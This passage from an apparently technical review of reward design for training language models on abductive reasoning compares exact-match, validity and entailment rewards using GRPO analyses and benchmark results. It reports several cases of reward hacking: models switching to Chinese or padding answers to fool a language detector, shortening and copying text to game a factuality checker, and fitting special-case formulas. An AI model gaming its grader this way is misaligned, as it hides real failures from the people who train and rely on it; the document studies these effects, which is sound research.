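For e-CARE, the question may also differ. In the dataset's published form, the selection task is to choose the cause of an event, while the generation task is to state the general principle that connects a given cause and effect.

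The Salimi survey used a judge model to assess whether each ART explanation was valid, given the two observations but not the reference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.0%. The average over all eleven models was 84.3%, and the weakest, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 64.6%. In a separate comparison with the human-written references, a judge model preferred GPT-5.4's explanation outright 71.3% of the time. Judge models may favour text written by other models, but a reward of 0 is hard to defend for explanations that often seem better than the reference.

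If both studies had graded the same answers, we could estimate the false-rejection rate directly. Let $v$ be the share of answers that are valid and $m$ the share that match the reference, and assume that every matching answer is valid. The false-rejection rate is then

$$\frac{v-m}{v} = 1-\frac{m}{v}$$

With $v = 0.843$ and $m = 0.382$, this gives about 55%. This figure is only illustrative, because the two studies used different models, prompts and judging instructions. The validity judge may also have been too lenient. The AbductionBench researchers read samples of their own judge's verdicts and revised its prompts, but did not systematically measure its quality.

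### How much of the gap is real difficulty?

About 16% of the ART explanations in the survey failed even when graded without a reference, and weaker models failed much more often than stronger ones.

ProofWriter offers a cleaner test because the reference and the grader stay the same when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, so any change in the score must come from the answers. In *AbductionBench*, writing out the reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E2B, a small model, from 15.3% to 52.7% and that of Qwen-3.5-4B from 16.0% to 52.0%, but lowered that of Gemma-4-E4B from 39.3% to 17.3%. The two large gains show that many of those models' original answers were bad, even if the grading was also flawed.

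The results on medical diagnosis are harder to interpret. DDXPlus is a dataset of patient cases, each with a recorded diagnosis. In the Salimi survey, GPT-5.4 put the recorded diagnosis among its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a list of candidates, and 63.0% of the time when it had to name three diseases itself. Recalling a disease without a list is surely harder than ranking it, but the judge model was also told to reject any diagnosis broader or narrower than the reference. If the reference is "pneumonia", an answer of "bacterial pneumonia" counts as a failure to find the disease.

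To separate difficulty from false rejection, researchers could have the same generated answers judged in two ways. Human annotators who had not seen the reference would decide whether each answer explains the observation, and the usual judge would decide whether it matches the reference. Each answer would then fall into one of four groups.

| | Matches the reference | Differs from the reference |
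|---|---|---|
| **Explains the observation** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Does not explain it** | Faulty reference or judge error | Real failure |

The study should also include a human baseline. A second person would write an explanation for each item, and the same judge would compare it with the first person's. If people matched each other only 40% of the time on ART, a model's score of 38.2% would be very weak evidence about its ability to explain things. If they matched 90% of the time, most of the model's shortfall from 100% would be due to the model itself.

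### Do softer similarity scores help?

A designer could reward closeness to the reference instead of requiring an exact match. Three scores are common. BLEU measures how many of an answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words in each text, so synonyms count as close.

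The Salimi survey reports all three for ART. It also reports BERTScore for UNcommonsense, a dataset that asks for explanations of unlikely outcomes, such as a woman having a terrible time on a date that sounded pleasant. For both datasets, a judge model compared each explanation with a human-written one. The table shows six of the eleven models. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model won.

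| Model | ART BLEU-4 | ART ROUGE-L | ART BERTScore | ART win rate | UNcommonsense BERTScore | UNcommonsense win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.03 | 17.9 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 89.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.83 | 21.7 | 55.2 | 46.6 | 89.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 3.54 | 20.5 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 89.1 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35 | 21.7 | 54.9 | 68.3 | 89.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.91 | 23.2 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 89.5 | 56.0 |
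| GPT-5.4 | 3.84 | 19.7 | 55.3 | 71.3 | 88.4 | 84.0 |

On ART, GPT-4o has the highest score on all three similarity metrics, but GPT-5.4 and Llama3.1 70B have the highest win rate. Qwen2.5 7B scores higher than GPT-5.4 on ROUGE-L, although the judge preferred Qwen's explanations to the human ones much less often than it preferred GPT-5.4's. The gap between similarity scores and win rates is larger on UNcommonsense, where Qwen2.5 3B has a higher BERTScore than GPT-5.4 but won 16.5% of its comparisons, while GPT-5.4 won 84.0%.

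Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between BERTScore and win rate is about 0.3 on ART and −0.25 on UNcommonsense. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The win rates come from a judge model and may be wrong too, though for UNcommonsense the survey instructed the judge not to reward length or polish. Only a very poor judge would give equally good explanations win rates of 16.5% and 84.0%.

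Using more references did not solve the problem on UNcommonsense, where BERTScore compares each answer with the closest of several human-written explanations and GPT-5.4 still ranks second from last.

Similarity scores can also be too high for wrong answers. For AbductionRules, the survey reports an F1 score over the words of the answer. If the correct answer is "The squirrel is smart", then "The squirrel is angry" scores 75 out of 100 because three of its four words match. Qwen2.5 3B found the correct fact only 20.0% of the time, but its average word-level F1 was 73.6.

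In the heavy ball example, if the reference is "The ball is red", a reward based on word overlap would give the wrong answer "The ball is blue" 0.75. The sound answer "The ball is made of iron" would get only 0.6, because just three of its six words occur in the reference. An exact-match reward would give both answers 0, so it would at least not favor the wrong one.

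## What does training against a single reference answer teach a model?

When a sound explanation is marked wrong during training, the next weight update makes the model less likely to give it, whereas the same mistake in a benchmark only makes the model's score too low. After enough of these updates, the model's answers come to reflect how the dataset's makers chose their reference answers.

### The best strategy is to guess the likeliest reference

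Imagine many prompts that present the same evidence but have different reference answers. Write $q(h)$ for the share of these prompts in which hypothesis $h$ is the reference, and $\pi(h)$ for the probability that the model answers $h$. The model earns 1 only when it answers $h$ and $h$ is also the reference, so its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_h \pi(h)\,q(h)$$

The model's expected reward is an average of the chances $q(h)$ that each answer $h$ is the reference, weighted by how often the model gives that answer. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the highest possible expected reward is the largest $q(h)$. The model reaches this maximum by always giving the answer most likely to be the reference.

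In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) show a model's answer about an underweight patient with a fever who is coughing up blood. The model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. Suppose these are also the chances that each diagnosis is the reference. A model that always answers tuberculosis gets an average exact-match reward of 0.40. A model that picks each diagnosis with the probability listed gets $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$. Exact-match reward therefore favours naming tuberculosis every time, even though 60% of these patients have something else.

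GRPO does not maximise this average exactly, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When only a few answers in a group match, each match gets a larger advantage, which helps the less common diagnoses. In an idealised version with very large groups, training settles where $q(h)/\sqrt{\pi(h)(1-\pi(h))}$ is the same for all three diagnoses. With these numbers, the model then answers tuberculosis 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, which is still much more one-sided than the evidence. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division, and it would train the model to always answer tuberculosis.

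Other rewards can also narrow a model's answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyse GRPO with a reward that treats all correct answers alike. They find that incorrect answers die out, and then the correct answer that was most likely at the start takes over. Exact match instead moves the model towards the dataset's reference answer, even if the model initially favoured another valid one.

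Puri and colleagues observed narrowing in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name one diagnosis for patients in DDXPlus, then sampled 30 answers for each of 5,000 test cases. Each set of 30 contained about four different diagnoses on average, compared with about eight from a version trained to list three diagnoses at a time. The single-answer model was more accurate when making one guess (50% against 42%). The comparison doesn't show how varied the answers were before training. In a coding task, where many different programs can be correct, the single-answer model also wrote essentially the same program three times.

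### A group of eight answers

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to one prompt. Six are sound, and one of those six matches the reference. An exact-match reward would give 1 only to the matching answer, while a validity reward would give 1 to all six sound answers.

| Answers | Number | Advantage under exact match | Advantage under a validity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, matches the reference | 1 | +2.65 | +0.58 |
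| Sound, differs from the reference | 5 | −0.38 | +0.58 |
| Unsound | 2 | −0.38 | −1.73 |

As with the heavy ball, the exact-match reward discourages sound answers other than the reference just as strongly as unsound ones. It discourages the unsound answers only about 22% as strongly as the validity reward does.

Over many prompts, exact match still favours sound answers if the references vary. Suppose each prompt has ten sound hypotheses, each equally likely to be the reference, and the model's six sound answers are random picks from the ten. Averaged over many groups, a sound answer gets an advantage of about +0.07 and an unsound one about −0.20. That gap is about 12% of the gap under a validity reward, so the model can learn to avoid unsound answers, but from a much weaker signal.

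Many groups provide no signal because every answer gets 0. If all eight answers are random picks from the ten sound hypotheses, the chance that none matches the reference is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The model has nothing to learn in this case, because all eight answers are sound. But in the other 57% of groups, exact match still pushes the model away from the sound answers that did not match.

Larger groups would contain a match more often but would take more compute. For a 90% chance of at least one match, the designer would need 22 answers per prompt with ten equally likely hypotheses and 186 for the block puzzle with 81 valid structures.

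### What false rejection costs in mathematics

Most measurements of false rejection during training come from mathematics, where the rejected answer is usually the reference answer written in another form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, sampled answers to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o judge whether they were correct. On the hardest dataset, the rule-based checkers accepted about 78% of correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and give answers that are harder to compare with the reference.

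The problem is worse for free text, the form most hypotheses in abductive tasks take. *General-Reasoner* (2025), a project on training models to reason in many subjects, tested a rule-based checker on 50,000 answers that a judge model had deemed correct. The checker accepted only 22.2% of them, and false rejections were most common when the answer was a list or a string of text.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how these errors affect training. They collected 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker had rejected and had two models judge them. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. During GRPO training, the checker falsely rejected about 20% of all sampled answers. Early in training, it found no correct answer in half of the groups, although only 35% had none. In the other 15% of groups,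 the model had solved the problem at least once but received no reward.

To fix this, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to re-examine every answer that the checker rejected. Using this small model when training Qwen2.5-7B raised the latter's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which they built from problems whose answers are hard to check. The score on that benchmark rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the average of the other three rose by 0.2 points. For a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average of the other three rose by 1.6 points. For the first model at least, false rejection mainly lowered scores on the kinds of problem where it was most common.

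Huang and colleagues found a similar overall effect. Adding a model-based second check raised the average score after training by 2.3 points in mathematics and 3.6 points in general science, where the rule-based checker accepted only 47% of correct answers.

A second check of this kind fixes the problem when the two answers mean the same thing, but valid answers that differ from the reference are rejected in mathematics too. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset of model answers that an earlier study had labelled as wrong. For 9.0% of the problems, the reference listed only some of the valid answers. Because of these incomplete references and failures to recognise equivalent answers, they discarded 16.4% of the supposedly wrong data. Their aim was to get a dataset of truly wrong answers, so they did not measure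 the effect of rejecting rival answers alone. Still, 9.0% is high for a subject that people often choose because its problems have a single answer.

### Is rejecting a rival explanation like random noise?

Several studies conclude that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards well. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the outcome depends on a quantity called $J$, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives an incorrect answer, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, then

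$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is above zero, $p$ keeps falling, and noise affects only how fast. When $J$ is below zero, the model gets worse.

When ten sound hypotheses are equally likely, exact match accepts a tenth of sound answers and, ideally, no unsound ones, so $J = 0.1$. According to this analysis, the model should eventually stop giving unsound answers. Late in training, the share of unsound answers, $p$, is about $3/(\eta t)$, compared with $4/(\eta t)^2$ for a perfect grader. Reducing that share to 1% would therefore take about 15 times as many updates as with a perfect grader, or about 45 times as many for the block puzzle. The analysis does not account for the limits of small groups. With 81 valid structures, about 91% of groups of eight would contain no match.

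Real training runs stop long before they reach this limit. In the coding experiments Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained with $J = 0.3$ and mostly false rejections scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 under a clean reward. With the same $J$ but mostly false acceptances, it scored 14.6. False rejection was the less harmful error, but it still lowered the final score by almost a quarter within a fixed training budget.

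A bigger problem is that the analysis assumes random errors, whereas exact match rejects the iron explanation whenever red is the reference. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. One grader rejected every answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers scored 0 at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct grader.

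This is reassuring for arithmetic, because a correct sum is still correct when written in Chinese. In an abductive task, though, the model avoids rejection by no longer offering the other explanation. If the dataset nearly always explains a ball's heaviness by its colour, a model can learn to mention colour and never material. Its answers would all be valid, so a validity test would not detect the loss. It would appear only when someone needed the other explanation, for example if the ball turned out to be blue.

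If the choice of reference follows no pattern, the model can't predict it for a new prompt, and the rejections resemble random noise. But training often repeats prompts with the same references, so the model can memorise them. In an experiment described in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced some correct mathematics answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. A Llama model earned nearly the same training reward however many answers they replaced, which they interpret as the model fitting the wrong answers. A model that can do this can presumably also memorise an arbitrary choice between two sound explanations.

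Methods designed for random noise are unlikely to help. Some of them estimate how often the grader errs and adjust the reward to compensate. Zhu and Kang tested one such method, along with several other improvements to GRPO, on data in which half of the references were wrong. None did better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points below training on clean data. That loss of accuracy may not carry over to abductive tasks, where the reference is normally sound, but the reason the correction failed probably applies to them too. The correction assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, but whether a reward rejects the iron explanation depends on the prompt.

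Systematic rejection can also stop learning entirely, because, as Egashira and colleagues point out, a model gets no useful signal in a domain where the grader rejects every answer. This could easily happen with everyday explanations under strict exact match. For the ART item where a couple spend a relaxing evening on the couch, a model could give thousands of correct explanations without producing the annotator's exact sentence. A judge model that ignores wording could accept paraphrases of that sentence, but it would still reject rival explanations.

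### A true cause or one annotator's choice

So far, $q(h)$ has been only the probability that $h$ is the reference. Whether it makes sense to reward $q(h)$ depends on where the reference came from.

Sometimes the reference records what actually happened, as when later tests confirm a diagnosis. In that case, $q(h)$ is the probability that $h$ is true given the evidence in the prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, \text{evidence}] = P(h \text{ is true} \mid \text{evidence})$$

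If 30% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, the answer "pneumonia" earns an average reward of 0.30. The reward for one patient is noisy because a lucky guess can score higher than a careful diagnosis, but the average over many patients correctly measures how probable each diagnosis is. If the goal is to find the true cause, a reward of 0 for a plausible but false diagnosis is not a grading error.

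*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reward. It turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. The model is given the patient's history and initial examination, orders one test at a time and has at most eight turns to reach a diagnosis. The diagnosis reward is 1 if a judge model finds that the diagnosis matches the one in the report, and 0 otherwise. The wording can differ, but any other disease earns nothing.

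The researchers first trained a 27-billion-parameter model on example consultations, which raised its accuracy on a diagnostic benchmark from 46% to 55%. Reinforcement learning with the diagnosis reward raised it to 69%, and adding a reward for choosing good tests raised it to 77%. So a strict reward for one diagnosis can be very useful, even though several diseases often fit the initial symptoms. The model can also order tests to rule out some of those diseases, which it couldn't do if it had to answer from the first description.

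Hsu and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for diagnoses that resembled the recorded one. The model soon settled on wrong diagnoses that involved the right organ system. These earned partial credit even though the diseases might require entirely different treatment.

Training cases can be unrepresentative even when every reference answer is true. Journals tend to publish reports of unusual cases, so a model trained on them may learn to expect rare diseases more often than it should in an ordinary clinic. The reward reflects how common each disease is in the dataset, which may differ from how common it is among the patients who will use the model.

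In other datasets, the reference is one annotator's choice among several equally good explanations. Then $q(h)$ is the probability that an annotator would write $h$. Suppose annotators explain the heavy ball by its colour 70% of the time and by its material 30% of the time. "The ball is red" then receives an average reward of 0.70 and "The ball is made of iron" receives 0.30, although the evidence supports them equally. The model maximizes its average reward by always answering "The ball is red", and it gets the additional 0.40 by predicting the annotators' habits.

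An exact-match reward can still teach a model to avoid contrived hypotheses, because annotators rarely choose them. Few would explain footprints on a beach by a cow wearing sandals, for example. But the reward can't distinguish this good judgement from annotators' habits, such as a preference for colours or for whichever explanation comes to mind first.

MedAction contains both kinds of reference. The diagnosis in a case report is meant to be the true cause, but the list of tests records what one group of doctors chose to do and write down. Other tests may have been just as reasonable. Hsu and colleagues therefore considered overlap with the documented list a poor measure of test selection. They gave credit for a documented test only if the model's leading diagnosis didn't move further from the correct one after the result. Compared with a reward for overlap alone, this raised accuracy from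 75% to 77% on one benchmark and left it at 73% on another. It had a larger effect on the share of tests after which the model's diagnosis moved further from the correct one, which fell from 15.2% to 4.6%.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that single-answer training makes models worse at recognising legitimate disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate what share of annotators would choose a given label, such as whether a post was hate speech. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which they class as trained with verifiable rewards, with ordinary chat models with the same base. The R1 models gave the better estimate in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% when annotators were closely divided. The models also differed in other parts of their training, and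 labelling posts isn't abduction. Still, a model that has learned to commit to one answer may well struggle most when people have good reasons to disagree.

### When exact match is good enough

Exact match is fair when the task allows only one valid hypothesis and the grader accepts it in any reasonable wording. AbductionRules meets the first condition by design, but its models sometimes failed on wording. A block puzzle that gives the total as 12 blocks meets both, because there is one valid structure and a program can compare grids exactly. Multiple-choice tasks also work, provided that the option marked correct is the best one listed.

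When several hypotheses are possible, exact match can still be reasonable if the reference records the true cause and the designer wants the single most probable answer. The grader must accept different wordings of that answer, and the model must sometimes produce it before training, or there will be nothing to reinforce. The training cases should also resemble those the model will face later. If users also need the other possible diagnoses, or an honest estimate of how likely each one is, the reward has to score those too.

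If the reference is only one annotator's choice, a designer can estimate the best possible average reward before training begins. Suppose two people independently write an explanation for each prompt, and their explanations match 40% of the time. The chance that two annotators agree on a prompt is the sum of $q(h)^2$, where $q(h)$ is the probability that an annotator writes explanation $h$. The highest $q(h)$, which is the best expected reward on that prompt, lies between this sum and its square root. The best possible average reward on new prompts is therefore between 40% and about 63%. If a model earns 80% on its training prompts, it must have memorised some of the references.

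## Can a reward check that the hypothesis entails the observation?

A designer doesn't need a reference answer if a program can test whether a hypothesis explains the observation. One such test checks whether the observation follows logically from the hypothesis and the background knowledge. Under this test, "The ball is made of iron" passes for the same reason as "The ball is red". Salimi and colleagues suggested this check in their survey, but the reward they later built for CEDAR-GRPO doesn't include it.

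### The logical definition of an explanation

Researchers in logic-based AI have used much the same definition since the late 1980s, and Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, a benchmark of abductive puzzles, gives a short version of it. Write $T$ for the theory, meaning the background facts and rules, $O$ for the observation, and $A$ for a list of assumptions that the task permits. A set of assumptions $H$ explains $O$ if it meets four conditions:

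- $T \cup H \models O$, so the observation follows from the theory and the hypothesis together.
- $T \cup H$ is consistent, so the hypothesis doesn't contradict the theory.
- $H \subseteq A$, so every assumption is on the permitted list.
- $H$ is minimal, so the observation no longer follows if we remove any part of $H$.

Suppose a lawn is wet in the morning. The theory has three rules: rain wets the lawn, the sprinkler wets it, and the hose wets it if the tap is on. The four permitted assumptions are that it rained, the sprinkler ran, the hose lay on the lawn, and the tap was on.

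Requiring entailment rules out the hose alone, because no water comes out until someone turns on the tap. It also rules out facts that merely fit the scene, such as the housemate's bicycle.

Consistency matters once the theory contains prohibitions. If a sensor keeps the sprinkler off whenever it rains, the hypothesis "it rained and the sprinkler ran" contradicts the theory. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so without the consistency condition, the theory and hypothesis together would explain a wet lawn and a dry one equally well.

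The list of permitted hypotheses excludes "the lawn is wet", which entails itself, but it also excludes any explanation the designer forgot. If a neighbour's paddling pool burst, a model that gives this explanation gets no reward, because the pool isn't on the list and the theory has no rule about pools. An entailment check can therefore still reject sound explanations, but the cause is now a gap in the theory or the list, and one new rule can fix it for every prompt that uses the theory.

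Minimality rules out unnecessary assumptions, such as a hose with the tap off when rain already explains the observation. A program can check for minimality by deleting each assumption in turn and testing whether the rest still entail the observation.

### What each reward would pay for

A hypothesis can include or omit each of the four assumptions, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible sets. Leaving the sensor aside, the lawn stays dry in only three of them: the empty set, the hose alone and the tap alone. The other 13 entail a wet lawn. Three of the 13 are minimal: rain, the sprinkler, and the hose with the tap on.

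Suppose the dataset's reference answer is rain, and a model gives six different answers.

| Answer | Exact match | Entailment alone | Entailment and minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sprinkler | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hose and tap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain and sprinkler | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, a reward for entailment alone gives the hose answer an advantage of −2.24 and each of the other five answers 0.45. A model can earn this reward on every prompt by assuming everything on the list. If the reward also requires minimality, the three good explanations get an advantage of +1 and the other three get −1.

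Requiring minimality can also reject a true explanation. If it rained after the sprinkler had run, "rain and sprinkler" is the full truth, but it scores 0. The designer also has to choose what "minimal" means. The definition above compares a set only with its own subsets, so the hose and tap pass. A rule that accepts only the fewest assumptions, like the one in AbductionRules, would reject them because rain explains the observation with just one.

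ProofWriter's answer sets come from an entailment test of this kind, with $H$ limited to a single fact. A reward for that dataset could run the theorem prover on each answer and give credit for any fact that passes.

### ABD: paying for each exception

Batzoglou's benchmark uses a solver to check a harder kind of hypothesis, a general rule about exceptions. Its 600 problems use artificial worlds of 9 to 12 objects. Objects can have the properties P and Q, and the relations R and S can hold between them. Each problem states a default rule, which holds for every object that is not abnormal, and shows several worlds in which some objects break the rule. The model must write one formula that defines "abnormal" and makes the rule hold in all of these worlds.

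Under one of the seven default rules, anything with relation R to something with property P has property Q, such as "anyone who supervises a trainee has an office". Suppose Ana in one world and Carl in another each supervise a trainee but have no office. Each also deputises for someone (relation S). The formula "x deputises for someone" then repairs both worlds.

Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, checks the formula against every object in every world, without using a reference answer. Batzoglou plants a formula in each problem to guarantee that a solution exists, but treats it as a by-product of building the problem and accepts any other formula that works.

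This is a weaker test than entailment. Calling Ana abnormal removes the conflict with the facts by stopping the rule from predicting that she has an office, but it doesn't imply that she has none. Calling everybody abnormal would remove the conflict too, so Batzoglou counts the exceptions and compares the total with the smallest number that could repair each world. If three other people in the two worlds also deputise for someone, the formula marks five people as abnormal when two would be enough, an excess of 1.5 per world.

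In some problems, the model isn't given all the facts about R and S. In 243 of them, a formula passes if it works for at least one way of filling in the missing facts. In another 162, it has to work for every way of filling them in.

Batzoglou tested eleven models from early 2026 or before, and the table shows seven of them. The solver scored each formula on the worlds in the prompt, then on five new worlds of the same kind. Formula size is the number of symbols in the formula's parsed form.

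| Model | Valid on the given worlds | Excess exceptions per world | Formula size | Valid on new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 1.84 | 11.1 | 64.8% |
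| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0% |

GPT-5.4 found the most economical repairs. In the problems where a formula didn't have to work for every possible way of filling in the missing facts, 56.8% of its valid formulas marked fewer exceptions than the planted one. An exact-match reward would have given all of those formulas 0.

But the formulas that had fewer exceptions than the planted one averaged about 90 symbols, and Batzoglou attributes their lower counts to long lists of special cases fitted to the worlds shown. Most of GPT-5.4's formulas failed on new worlds. Across models, formulas no longer than the planted one stayed valid 85% of the time, and longer ones 28%. A reward for validity with a penalty per exception would therefore probably push a model towards case lists. Scoring the formula on a few hidden worlds or penalizing length would reduce that incentive.

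How a formula fails also depends on whether facts are missing. With all facts visible, 87% of Claude Opus 4.6's formulas were valid on the new worlds, but their average excess was 2.66 exceptions per world, up from 1.26 on the given ones. When a formula had to work for every way of filling in the missing facts, validity fell from 99% to 49%.

Batzoglou also made the problems harder to solve with shortcuts. A program collected simple rival formulas, including ones that models had written earlier, and added worlds where those formulas failed or scored poorly. It discarded a problem if any rival still scored well.

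### DeFAb: checking the side effects

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) builds theories from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes' products do. In nearly all of its 225,507 tasks, it deletes a fact or a rule, and the model has to supply one that restores a lost conclusion. This is close to the entailment test above. In the other 123 tasks, an observation contradicts one of the theory's predictions, and the model has to write an exception. An exception can fix one prediction and spoil others, so *DeFAb* recomputes everything the theory predicts after the model has edited it.

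Write $E(D)$ for the predictions of the original theory, $E(D_h)$ for those of the edited one, and $q$ for the prediction that turned out wrong. The verifier accepts a well-formed exception if

$$q \notin E(D_h) \quad \text{and} \quad E(D) \setminus \{q\} \subseteq E(D_h)$$

The formula requires a revised theory to drop the wrong prediction and keep all the others. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem using a theory that all birds fly and a penguin that doesn't. Exempting all birds fails because the theory no longer predicts that the other birds fly. Exempting only the observed penguin passes, even though the theory still predicts that the next penguin can fly. If the theory mentions a second penguin, the formula rejects even the sensible exception for all penguins, because that exception removes a second prediction.

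The evaluation confirmed that narrow repairs were enough. Simple symbolic search, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all 336 test tasks. Four other models produced 1,054 failures in total. Of these, 652 broke the required answer format, 366 hit the token limit, and only 36 were well-formed answers with incorrect logic. In training, a reward of 0 for each failure would mostly have taught the models to format their answers.

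Cooper and colleagues are developing a version that lists further cases the exception should cover and others it should not. The verifier would accept any exception that sorts these cases correctly. They also plan to compare a model trained on verified exceptions with one trained on rejected ones. They had not run this experiment by October 2026, and Batzoglou trained no models, so there is no evidence yet from either benchmark that a solver's verdict is a good training signal for abduction.

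### When a classifier replaces the solver

A solver needs rules, and nobody has written out the rules about fountains, pennies and wishes. For ordinary language, designers can use a classifier trained for natural language inference, which takes a premise and a statement and assigns one of three labels. *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (2025) defines entailment as the statement following from the premise, contradiction as the statement conflicting with the premise, and neutral as neither.

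In an abductive reward, the premise would combine the background and the model's hypothesis, and the statement would be the observation. For example, given that Brad threw a penny into the fountain and made a wish, the classifier would predict whether it follows that he walked away whistling. The same classifier could check consistency by testing whether the hypothesis contradicts the background.

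Most work on such rewards tests entailment in the opposite direction, with a source document as the premise and the model's own text as the conclusion. In an early example, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise BBC news articles. They rewarded each summary by the log-probability that a classifier gave to "entailment", with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

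After this training, the classifier accepted 94.7% of the largest model's summaries, up from 63.9%. Human raters, who had to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article, also found more summaries fully supported, but only 56.6%, up from 27.3%. Many of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that wasn't in the article, and the classifier had accepted most of these. The dataset's reference summaries had the lowest share fully supported, at 23.6%, so a reward for matching them would have taught the model to invent details.

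Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had become vaguer, for example by replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". The smallest model's summaries became half as long as the references.

The same problem was worse in a more recent experiment. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model that answers questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker called MiniCheck classified as supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and the share of text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. The model gave the correct short answer in 27.6% of cases, down from 45.5%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the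 model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Their remedy was to reward each sentence separately, giving credit only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and the question alone doesn't imply it. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences than before. Human annotators who checked one of the models found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

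An abductive reward would probably encourage the opposite trick. Saying less is safer when the model's text is the statement under test, but here the text is part of the premise, so saying more is safer because each extra assumption can only help the observation follow. A model would then learn to add more causes, as with the wet lawn, or to include the observation in its hypothesis. Minimality is harder to enforce here than with a solver, since the program has to split a paragraph into separate assumptions before it can remove them one at a time.

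An entailment check can also usefully supplement a reward for correct answers. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, training on task score alone lowered the faithfulness of a small model's reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward from a model that checks each step against the context raised faithfulness and increased the score on one set of tasks from 53.5 to 56.0.

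*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses an inference classifier to guide a search through possible answers, with a heavy penalty for contradictions. The classifier compares each sentence with one piece of evidence at a time and keeps the best score. This wouldn't work for the hose and the tap, because neither statement entails a wet lawn without the other. For an abductive reward, the classifier has to assess the whole hypothesis at once.

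### How often do the checkers err?

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report results on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The best published checkers reach a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of about 79.5%. Two commercial models, each tested on its own, accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 66% of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, combines three models and performs more evenly, accepting 82% of supported claims and catching 77% of unsupported ones.

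False acceptance is therefore the bigger worry, unlike with exact match. If only 20% of a model's hypotheses entailed the observation, a checker with the error rates of the two commercial models would rightly accept about 18% of all answers and wrongly accept about 27%, so 60% of the rewarded answers would not entail the observation. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers, $J$, would be about 0.55, which is still much better than the 0.1 of exact match with ten equally likely hypotheses. As with exact match, though, the errors follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit.

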